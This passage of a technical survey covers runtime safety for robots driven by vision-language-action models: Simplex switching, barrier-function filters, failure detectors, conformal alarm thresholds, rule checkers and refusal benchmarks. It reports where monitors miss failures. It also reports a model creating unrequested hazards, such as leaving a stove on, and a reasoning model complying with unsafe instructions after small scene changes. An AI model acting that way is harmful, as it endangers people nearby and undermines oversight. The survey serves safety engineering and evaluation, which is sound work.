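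Simplex has been useful in industry because formally verifying all control software is "often impractical" (Bak, 2009, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*). In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied it to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

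A later version also removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. This approach could help with walking robots, whose balancing software nobody has certified, but the monitor would have to predict falls accurately and in time.

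### How fast a robot may approach an obstacle

A wheeled robot that brakes in a straight line is a simple case of Simplex. Its fallback controller applies the brakes. At speed v and with braking power a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is recoverable if the free distance d is longer than that. The robot also travels v · t during the delay t before the brakes act. The switching rule is therefore

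v · t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

which gives a maximum speed of

v = −a · t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

A robot with half a metre of free space that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop in time from about 0.90 metres per second if the delay before braking is 0.1 seconds, but only from about 0.78 metres per second if the delay is 0.25 seconds.

Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify a more general rule that also covers robots that follow curves or are still accelerating when they have to brake. They left the speeds, delays and braking powers as symbols, so an engineer can insert a particular robot's values without repeating the proof. A second version covers obstacles that move no faster than a known maximum speed. The table applies their rules to the same half metre and braking power.

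| Situation | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle stands still, robot holds its speed during the delay | 0.90 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| Obstacle stands still, robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay | 0.81 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, robot holds its speed | 0.19 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The robot can barely move when someone is walking towards it, and the rule for moving obstacles guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if the two touch. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety, and they point out that a robot could satisfy it by stopping where nobody can avoid hitting it. Their stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave other people enough room to stop. For example, if a porter pushes a bed at 1.5 metres a second, needs one second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second squared, a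 robot that stops in front of the bed must leave more than 2.6 metres.

The formula also shows why the check should run separately from the VLA. If the robot observed the scene only once per 2.5-second batch of actions from π0.5, its speed limit with half a metre of free space would fall to 0.19 metres a second, even if nothing else moved.

### Filters that correct a command

A safety filter changes the main controller's command as little as possible, rather than replacing it entirely as Simplex does, so the robot can keep working near a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) laid the foundations of the method and demonstrated it on cruise control and lane keeping in cars.

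The designer first chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For collisions, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter then allows a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The robot may approach the limit quickly while it is far away, but only slowly when it is close. At the limit, h may not decrease at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property called forward invariance.

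Suppose α(h) equals h, with distance in metres and speed in metres a second. An arm half a metre from an obstacle may then approach it at up to 0.5 metres a second, and an arm 10 centimetres away at up to 0.1. If the VLA commands 0.8 metres a second towards the obstacle from half a metre away, the filter reduces the speed in that direction to 0.5 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The filter solves a quadratic program, a standard calculation, to find the smallest change that satisfies the condition. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists later uses of the method in drones, groups of robots and walking robots.

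Filters can also cause problems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering, a rapid alternation between corrections, as one reason to prefer Simplex on computers with limited resources. Filters can also create resting points short of the goal, a problem named in the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). The robot then stands safely in front of an obstacle and never goes around it.

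Because a robot could meet every collision requirement by never moving, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot could reach a goal and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving and doesn't block the way forever. A similar assumption could fail in a home, where a family may well leave a chair in the hallway all night.

### When the assumptions fail

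All these guarantees depend on accurate distance measurements. If a camera reports 0.6 metres when the true distance is 0.5, and the delay is 0.1 seconds, the speed rule allows 1 metre a second. The robot then hits the obstacle at about 0.45 metres a second. If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 10 centimetres, the robot can subtract that amount from each reading. A reading of 0.5 metres then counts as 0.4, which lowers the allowed speed from 0.90 to 0.80 metres a second. Mitsch and colleagues proved that safety still holds when sensor errors are bounded in this way, but no such bound exists for a camera that misses the person altogether.

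A safety filter's performance depends partly on how well the robot senses its surroundings. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the exact state of the scene with filters that worked from camera images and language, using the same 50 scenes for each task. The filters with exact information completed more tasks, with comparable or fewer collisions. The image-based filters still reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high when the robot had to grab an object or wipe a surface.

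A filter also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it will keep the gripper away from the cup the robot was sent to fetch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies this target from the VLA's attention, a measure of which parts of the image most influence its output, and removes the target from the list of obstacles. This avoids using a second model but makes the filter depend on the VLA it is meant to check. If the VLA mistook a hand for the cup, the filter could stop keeping the gripper away from the hand.

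Braking power can change too. If a wet floor halves it, the robot allowed to travel at 0.90 metres a second would need 0.91 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle half a metre away at 0.64 metres a second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a machine's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a version that tolerates such failures. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) extended barrier functions to cover disturbances in the equations of motion. A simpler precaution is to assume the worst braking power expected on any floor in the building with the heaviest load, and accept a slower robot.

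The fallback controller must also be available whenever the monitor switches to it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller themselves run correctly, so a crash of the computer they share with the main controller could disable all three. Stopping may also be the wrong response, because a cart that brakes in a fire door blocks the exit.

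In practice, the proof often covers only part of the robot's control system. *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026) describes a 6,000-kilogram robot with a learned route planner and a supervisory program that switches it to braking and a safe return. The paper proves only that the wheels follow their commanded speeds within a bounded error. The evidence that the switch works comes from experiments in which the robot recovered from deliberately introduced faults. These experiments support the design, but they do not prove that the switch would work for untested faults.

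### The wrong medicine, delivered safely

Every proof described so far would still hold if a hospital robot gave a patient someone else's medicine, as long as it travelled at a permitted speed, stopped well short of the bed and handed over the cup without touching anyone. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*LEASH*, 2026) make the same criticism of barrier functions, which address only hazards that someone has specified in advance as limits on the robot's state. Their example is a robot arm that follows a collision-free path but puts an electronic device into water.

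Engineers can turn part of such a hazard into a formula. A supervisory program could keep the gripper closed unless the barcode on the cup matches both the patient's wristband and the medication order. That program would be small enough for model checking. But the proof would not cover the case where the pharmacy put the wrong tablets in the cup. A doctor may also change the prescription after an offline robot last received the list of orders, and the barcode would then match an order that no longer applies.

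Other requirements are hard to express as formulas. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, used a second model to check a conversational model's behaviour in settings that included autism therapy at home. They say that their system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because its estimate of the situation is uncertain and social norms are hard to express as rules. Proving that a care robot will not frighten a confused patient is difficult for the same reasons.

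### How a filter can derail a learned controller

Even a filter that works perfectly can stop a robot from doing its job. A VLA learns from demonstrations, usually recorded while a person steers the robot along a direct path. When a filter pushes the arm off that path, the model receives camera images of situations that its training data hardly covered, and its next actions become unreliable.

Huang, Chang and colleagues measured this effect on a real robot arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle blocked the shortest path. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and method. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle every time. With a filter based on a control barrier function, it never hit the obstacle, but π0.5 completed only one run in 20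 on each task.

Their remedy was to vary the training data without increasing the amount. All the models learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations of the task and 150 more. In one version, those 150 followed curved or sideways paths with no obstacle in the way. In another, a person steered the arm over or around an obstacle. The table shows how many of the 20 runs completed the task without a collision.

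| Model and task | No filter | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| π0.5, drawer | 0 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 |

The improvement for π0.5 is far too large to be chance. The results for GR00T N1.5 are less clear, because its increase from 8 to 14 on the drawer task could be partly luck with so few runs. On the sponge task, the filter did not reduce the number of completed runs, since the unfiltered model had finished seven while hitting the obstacle. How much a filter disrupts a VLA therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. The test was also hard, because every run had an obstacle, which made the filter intervene far more often than it would on a clear table.

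The filter was still needed after better training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in only 50% and 35% with unfamiliar ones. With the filter on, there were no collisions in the 240 runs with familiar obstacles, which is good evidence that it works when it detects the obstacle. However, its formula covered only the arm's hand, so it would not keep the elbow away from a bystander.

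Another approach is to slow the arm along its original path, so that the VLA receives only familiar scenes as input. Huang and colleagues note that slowing down fails when the robot has to go around an obstacle. An offline robot would then wait until someone moved it, which may be acceptable in a staffed ward but could leave a job unfinished all day in an empty house.

### What fits on the robot's own computer

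Most of these methods need little computing power. Engineers run model checking on their own machines before the robot is used, and only a small program goes on the robot. Calculating the speed limit takes one square root per decision. Simplex ran on a personal computer in 1995, and switching rules that look only one control period ahead still need very little computation, although *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that such rules can become overcautious. Calculating every position the robot could reach takes more work. Some versions of Simplex set a time limit for this calculation and use a stored safe sequence of commands if it doesn't finish.

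A barrier-function filter also needs little computation. With one obstacle and no other limits, a short formula gives the smallest correction, and an ordinary processor can calculate it in far less time than one VLA call takes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the VLA ran 15 times a second and the low-level controller 1,000 times a second.

Finding the obstacle takes much more computing. The filter used a neural network to locate it in a camera image and a depth camera to estimate its shape. On a robot whose graphics processor is already running a VLA, this could increase the delay t and so lower the safe speed. A laser scanner that measures distance directly avoids most of that work, but it cannot distinguish a cup from a hand.

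If the safety software shares a computer with the main controller, a runaway program could use up the processing time the safety software needs. Sha and colleagues suggested preventing this by giving the safety software a higher priority. The robot still needs a separate safety processor, such as the one on Nvidia's board, in case the whole computer freezes.

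## Laboratory tests of monitors that detect a failing robot

A watchdog can stop a robot whose computer has frozen, but not one that has missed a cup and carries on with an empty gripper. The missed grasp triggers no fault signal because no component has broken. The vision-language-action (VLA) model still sends valid commands on time, the motors follow them, and a safety filter has nothing to correct.

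This results from training by imitation, the method used to train most VLAs according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). This training makes the demonstrated movement more probable but doesn't check whether the task worked, and the model outputs some movement for every image it receives. In one simulated run in *SAFE* (2025), the open model OpenVLA missed its grasp and went straight on to the placing movement.

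A failure detector is a monitor that estimates whether a robot is failing at its current task. Most detectors repeatedly calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They calculate the score from different information, which matters because robots fail in different ways. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes erratic movement, which can knock things over and needs a fast alarm, from steady movement that doesn't accomplish the task, such as stalling or putting an object in the wrong place.

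### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

A monitor with a low alarm threshold catches more failures but interrupts more successful runs. Many researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms and needs data only from successful runs.

Suppose a hospital has recorded 99 successful deliveries and wants no more than 5% of future successful deliveries to trigger an alarm. An engineer runs the detector on each recording, notes the highest score it reached, and sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position

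⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

where n is the number of recorded runs, α is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. The 99 scores leave 100 places where the next one could fall: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the next successful delivery takes place under the same conditions, each place is equally likely. Only five places lie above the 95th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

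The threshold often varies during a run, because a score that is normal near the end of a task may indicate a problem at the start. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) both calculate this varying threshold from successful runs.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of recordings the hospital might have made. With one particular set of 99 independent runs, the long-run rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs. With only ten, even a threshold at the highest recorded score would give a false alarm in about one in 11 new successful runs.

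The method also does not guarantee how many failures a detector will catch. A detector that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% target but catch only 5% of the failures.

The 5% limit on the false-alarm rate assumes that the new successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so that the order of the runs carries no information. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Moving the robot to another ward can violate it, because different lighting or an unfamiliar trolley can raise the scores of good deliveries, and the 5% limit then no longer holds. In a home, a new set of plates might have the same effect.

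### Reading the model's internal activations

A VLA calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving an image and sending a movement. *SAFE* reports that activations from failing runs tend to lie close together, even when the runs belong to different tasks. Its detector is a small network that turns the activations of the VLA's last layer into a failure score. The network learns from runs that are each labeled a success or a failure.

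The researchers tested the detector with three vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation and with one on a real Franka arm, where they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On simulated tasks not used in training the detector, its two versions averaged 0.77 and 0.78, ranging from 0.71 to 0.85 across models and simulators. The detector added less than a millisecond to each VLA call.

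*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on successful runs, so nobody has to let the robot fail to collect examples. The detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that estimates how much of the task remains. Its training labels come from elapsed time, so they don't have to be added by hand. In a 20-second demonstration, the correct answer is 1 at the start, 0.5 after ten seconds and 0 at the end. If the estimate is still 0.9 after ten seconds, the robot has fallen behind a normal run and the alarm goes off.

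They compared this probe with both versions of SAFE on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of which failed. The table shows the results at thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

| Detector | Failed runs used in training | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | None | 19% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
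| SAFE, simple network | 300 | 8% | 77% | 75% of the way through |
| SAFE, network with memory | 300 | 37% | 72% | 53% of the way through |

An alarm this late could still end a robot's long search for a missing spoon, but it would often come after a glass had fallen. All three detectors also missed about a quarter or more of the failures.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well the probe separated normal moments from failed ones in 120 runs of six tasks on a real Franka arm. They report an overall ROC-AUC of 0.78, although the mean of their six task scores is 0.72. The score for pouring coffee beans into a bowl was 0.26, worse than chance. They suggest that a spill covers too little of the image to change the activations much. But the pouring score rose to 0.84 in a separate test of tasks left out of training. Each task had only 20 runs, so such a large swing reflects the small sample more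 than the task itself.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE's detector under changed conditions. They calibrated it on ordinary runs of a real arm, then added clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. Their measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With the VLA π0, the original detector scored 0.41. The score rose to 0.54 when they added runs deliberately varied with toys on the table or reworded instructions to the training and calibration data.

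An alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because well over half the runs failed. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector, because its scores are averages over nine thresholds and a well-chosen one might do better. With a second model, π0-FAST, the detector using varied data did score higher than the constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail when conditions change in ways the recorded data doesn't cover. A hospital would therefore do better to record its own calibration runs in the ward where the robot will work, by day and by night, than to rely on the manufacturer's.

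### Comparing successive plans

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that plans 50 movements may carry out only the first ten before it plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. If one plan takes the robot to the left of a cup and the next takes it to the right, the robot may hit the cup. Agia's detector, STAC, generates many versions of each plan, measures how much the versions of successive plans differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences during the run. It needs no training and uses only successful runs to set the threshold for detecting a failure.

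Agia tested STAC on diffusion policies, learned controllers that turn random noise into a plan in small steps. In a simulation where two robots closed a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successes. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robot mostly failed by consistently doing the wrong thing. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught eight of ten failures, after an average of 9.8 seconds, and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The threshold came from ten successful runs, too few for a 5% guarantee under the rule above.

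Generating extra plans with a large model takes a lot of computation. *SAFE* reports that on a desktop graphics card, producing ten plans instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. The original version of STAC used 256 plans. A variant that needs less computation compares a single plan with the next one.

Results for consistency checks differ widely between tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one such check, STAC, on the model π0.5 and measured a ROC-AUC of 0.48, which is no better than chance. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a consistency check on the same model with different tasks. That check caught 82% of failures and stopped at most about 5% of successful runs. A buyer can't assume that a published detection rate will apply to another set of tasks.

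### Comparing images with movement

Some failures begin in the camera feed. If it freezes, the vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps receiving an old image while the arm moves. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by using the joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image, and by testing whether the image changes as it should when the arm moves. The method needs no training. If the problem looks repairable, the software corrects the image and checks the resulting plan before the arm carries it out; otherwise, it stops the arm.

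They tested it on π0 with 40 tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulator of household tasks for robot arms, and ran each task 50 times per condition. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot completed the task.

| Disturbance | π0 alone | π0 with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Pattern covering part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
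| Planned movements drifting off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When the camera feed froze permanently, all 2,000 runs ended in a controlled stop, on average 2.0 movement steps after the software detected the problem. With the stop function switched off, the arm made another 259 movements. A cruder rule that paused on old images never let the robot finish a task when every image was slightly late.

The first row suggests that ActFovea rarely interrupts a healthy run. But Yu and colleagues created all the disturbances themselves in simulation, and their software stops the arm without guaranteeing that the arm avoids a collision. ActFovea also addresses only part of the problem, because a robot with a perfect camera image can still choose the wrong bottle.

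### Comparing attention with successful runs

OGAM, a detector by Darwish and colleagues, is designed to catch failures like the one with the wrong bottle. It uses the VLA's attention, a measure of which image areas are influential, which one of the safety filters also used to identify its target. The detector divides this attention among the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper, and everything else. It then compares how these shares change over time with how they changed in a successful run of the same task, stretching time where necessary so that a slow run still matches. If the difference stays above a threshold for three seconds, the robot stops. The detector ignores the first two seconds, so the earliest possible stop is five seconds into a run.

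Training required no failures. The test used ten simulated kitchen tasks, each with 13 rewordings of its instruction and a limit of 20 seconds.

| Model | Failures stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of a correct stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

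The 100% detection rate for π0.5 is based on 11 failures, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 76%. The researchers used recordings to work out when the robots would have been stopped, so no robot had to halt mid-task. The detector mostly missed failures in which the model's attention was on the right object but the gripper failed to grasp it.

In the main test, the simulator gave OGAM perfect outlines of the objects. On a real robot, OGAM would need a second neural network to outline them, which would take computing time from the VLA. When such a network replaced the simulator's outlines for most objects, detection fell by at most five percentage points.

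None of these detectors could replace a protective stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 4.8 metres during OGAM's three-second wait alone.

### A second model that watches the video

A vision-language model can judge from video whether a robot is failing, using a written description of the task and no training on that robot. Agia gave GPT-4o the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. In the simulated box task, it caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successes. With only a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure. On the real chair task, it caught nine out of ten failures with no false alarms.

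Running GPT-4o alongside STAC caught all ten chair failures, with one false alarm in ten successes. The two methods complement each other because video shows a stuck robot more clearly than a jittering one. However, GPT-4o ran in the cloud and took 14 seconds on average to answer. A robot without a network connection could not use it, and nobody at the manufacturer could watch the robot either.

Smaller models could run on site. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates task progress from video. Without further training, it caught 33% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. After further training on 300 successes and 300 failures from the test tasks, it caught 72%, about as many as SAFE. Each estimate took about 550 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for the Progress Probe.

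The next table summarises what each approach would demand of an offline robot.

| Detector | Extra computing | Tested on | Needs the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Under 1 ms per VLA call | Simulators, real arm | No |
| Progress Probe | 0.026 ms | Simulator, real arm | No |
| STAC | Many extra plans per call; far less with single plans | Simulators, real mobile robot | No |
| ActFovea | Image checks, plus extra VLA calls when something looks wrong | Simulator | No |
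| OGAM | Attention maps, object outlines, a language model to interpret the request | Simulator | No, if the language model is on board |
| Robometer | About 550 ms per reading | Simulator, real arm | No |
| GPT-4o on video | About 14 s per answer | Simulators, real mobile robot | Yes |

The timings come from desktop or workstation hardware, not from the compact computers that robots carry. This hardly matters for SAFE and the Progress Probe, because they reuse numbers the VLA has already calculated. But Robometer would have to share a processor with a VLA that, in Xu and colleagues' timings, often had trouble running fast enough even on its own.

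### When most alarms are false

Laboratory tests often contain about as many runs in which the robot fails as runs in which it succeeds. A robot good enough to sell will fail much less often, so a larger share of alarms will be false if the monitor's error rates stay the same.

In an invented example, a hospital robot attempts 200 tasks a day and fails at four of them, or 2%. Its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes. On an average day, the detector produces 3.6 true alarms and 19.6 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of failures and successes, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

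Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would still leave 9.8 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. If the robot were more reliable, a smaller share of the alarms would be real. With a robot that failed at only 0.5% of tasks, the monitor would raise 0.9 true alarms and 19.9 false ones a day.

Someone has to walk to an offline robot each time it raises an alarm, and staff who find nothing wrong five times out of six may stop going. The detector could instead make the robot pause and try again, then call for help only if the score stays high. That would suit a robot that has failed to pick up a towel, but not one that has already spilled a drink.

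### Testing instructions nobody trained for

A detector matters less if tests before use have already shown which tasks a robot can't do. Darwish and colleagues generated such tests systematically by combining the action phrases from LIBERO's standard instructions ("put … on …", "open …") with the objects in one kitchen scene, which gave 234 possible instructions. They reduced these to 90 by testing every pair of elements at least once instead of every full combination. Three of the 90 were standard tasks and 87 were new.

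A language model classified 24 of the 87 new tasks as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. Human reviewers who could not see these labels agreed with 85% of them. All four vision-language-action models (VLAs) had completed all ten standard tasks, but none completed any of the 24 new tasks labeled feasible.

OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted one of its trained tasks in 43 of the 87 runs, whatever the instruction was. In 13 runs it created a hazard that nobody had requested, for example by tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove switched on. Rewording a familiar instruction also reduced the success rate from 100% to between 48% and 92%, depending on the model.

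The four models received their final training on this simulator's small set of tasks, and all the new instructions came from one scene, so a commercial robot with broader training may do better. But a perfect score on standard tasks did not predict how the models would handle a new combination of the same objects and verbs. A buyer should therefore test the instructions that staff or family members will give, including different wordings of each.

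An offline robot could also keep a list of the instructions it has carried out successfully and decline all others. OGAM suits this because it needs a successful run for comparison, so the robot could refuse before moving if it has no such run on record. The robot would still need an onboard language model to recognize that "tidy the bottle away" matches an item on the list.

### From short tests to months of use

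The real-robot evaluations in *SAFE*, Agia, and Bhardwaj and colleagues add up to about 920 runs. The hospital robot in the invented example would pass that number in five days. Failures that occur once in 10,000 tasks are unlikely to appear in tests of this size, and those failures may include the ones that injure people.

Laboratory runs are also short and separate. A researcher puts the objects back before each run and watches the robot for perhaps 20 seconds. In an unattended house, the robot starts each task with the kitchen as the last task left it. Li and colleagues point out that a single error can spread through a long sequence of actions. If the robot knocks over a jug while fetching a plate, a detector that checks each task separately could still record a success.

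Many tests time alarms only from the start of a run, but in a home with an offline robot, the time between a failure and its alarm would matter more. *FailureSpot* takes a more useful approach, in which researchers went through each run frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first missed an object, got stuck or moved at random.

The robot also changes over months. Dust on a lens, a worn gripper or a bumped camera could gradually move the monitor's scores for good runs towards the threshold. A software update could change the scores more abruptly, because a probe trained on one version of a VLA may not fit the activations of the next.

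A site could correct for slow changes by recalculating the threshold every month from recent runs. This needs no internet connection and hardly any computing, since it only involves sorting a list of scores. But somebody would have to confirm that each of those runs succeeded, and a household that bought the robot to save time may not do it.

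## Laboratory tests of whether robots refuse unsafe tasks or ask for help

A failure detector raises an alarm when a robot's behaviour departs from that of successful runs, so it gives no warning when the robot correctly follows a mistaken instruction. To avoid such errors, the robot has to refuse the task or ask about it before it moves. Several safeguards make this possible, but in most published tests the models went ahead unless their prompt specified when to refuse or ask.

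### Hazards that depend on meaning

Researchers use the term "semantic safety" for protection against hazards that come from what objects are and what people will do with them. For example, a home robot might put a leaking bottle of bleach on the shelf above the salad. Its force sensor and laser scanner would give the same readings if the bottle held vinegar. A robot that delivers the wrong medicine at a safe speed creates the same kind of hazard.

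*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* uses realistic images and videos of scenes that turn from safe to unsafe to test whether a model perceives the risk, reasons about it and triggers an intervention. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model analyzes a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. The developer chose this single example, so it does not indicate how often the model gets such scenes right.

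### Turning written rules into checks

Many workplaces already have written rules against hazards of this kind, and software can check a robot's plan against them. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), RoboGuard does this with temporal rules. A temporal rule states what must or must not happen before or after something else. For example, a kitchen might forbid a robot that has touched bleach from touching food until someone has cleaned its gripper. If the plan is "pick up bleach, put it under the sink, pick up lettuce", it fails the check at the third step, before the robot starts moving.

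This only works if there is a plan with named steps. A VLA outputs movements, so another layer has to write the plan.

LabGuard, a system for laboratory robots, checks individual actions during the work. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, illustrate it with the rule that nobody should mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach:

1. A language model translates the rule into a form with six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to test, the severity and the response.
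2. Software rejects the form if a field is missing or it does not recognise a substance.
3. A compiler turns the form into a small checking program.
4. When the robot's controller proposes to pour something, the program looks up what the destination container already holds. It then allows the action, changes it or blocks it.

This division of work suits an offline robot because only the last step has to run on the robot, and that step needs no language model. The first three steps can take place before the robot is used, on any computer, with a person reviewing the result.

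Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical databases and experts, and added paraphrases to reach 812 examples. They tested the system on rules from sources it had not trained on and ran the resulting checks in a simulated laboratory. The table compares ways of translating the rules.

| Translation method | Unsafe events | False interventions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
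| Pattern matching without a language model | 34.2% | 8.3% | 72.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, untrained for this job | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% |
| 72-billion-parameter model, untrained for this job | 32.4% | 8.7% | 75.8% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the rules | 28.7% | 7.5% | 78.4% |
| Full LabGuard system, built on the trained model | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

The small trained model did better than one nine times its size, but the difference could be chance because results varied by six to nine percentage points between test sets. The fall from 39.5% to 23.8% is between robots that both had checks, so it does not measure how much safer a robot with checks is than one without.

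An unsafe-event rate of 23.8% would be far too high for a laboratory with real acid. Part of the problem is the translation, because the full system reproduced the exact condition to test for only 23.1% of the rules. A chemist who read the forms beforehand could correct many of these errors. She would also have to check for forms the software had rejected, since those rules provide no protection until someone rewrites them.

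The simulator also supplied the contents and temperature of every container. A real robot would have to read labels or keep its own record, which would become wrong as soon as someone topped up a flask by hand.

### A reasoning model that can refuse to call the VLA

Written rules cover only the hazards that somebody thought of, but a reasoning model can also draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that bleach is poisonous. In Google's design, the reasoning model sends the vision-language-action (VLA) model a short command for each step of a task, and it refuses a step by not sending the command. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes explicit reasoning about safety violations as part of this design. Withholding a command reliably stops the step only if nobody can send commands to the VLA directly.

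Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July 2026. Parada explains that it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human intervention when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that it covers monitoring the surroundings. Both announcements leave the details to a separate safety report, and neither gives a score on the benchmark. According to gmagazine, Google has published the data, so outsiders can run the test themselves.

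The other results for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the current reasoning model, also come from Google alone. Hansen and Xu report that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work by itself once the area was clear.

Another test measured how well the model follows a task on video. The model assigned frames to the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing if the levels were equally common. When locating a key event, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. A second of extra pouring can overfill a cup, so a reasoning model that catches most mistakes may still catch them too late to prevent a scald.

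ER 2 did less well in an independent test of its refusals. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, gave the model written safety rules and 1,121 instructions with pictures of the place where the robot would carry them out. The makers of the dataset had labelled every instruction unsafe. ER 2 refused 846, or about 75%, by a generous count that included plans that replaced the task with a safer one or removed the hazard first. Some of the remaining 275 responses were too unclear to classify, so the model complied with at most one unsafe instruction in four. When the researchers added one ordinary object to the picture, the model complied with some instructions it had previously refused, most often those that were hazardous only in combination with the scene.

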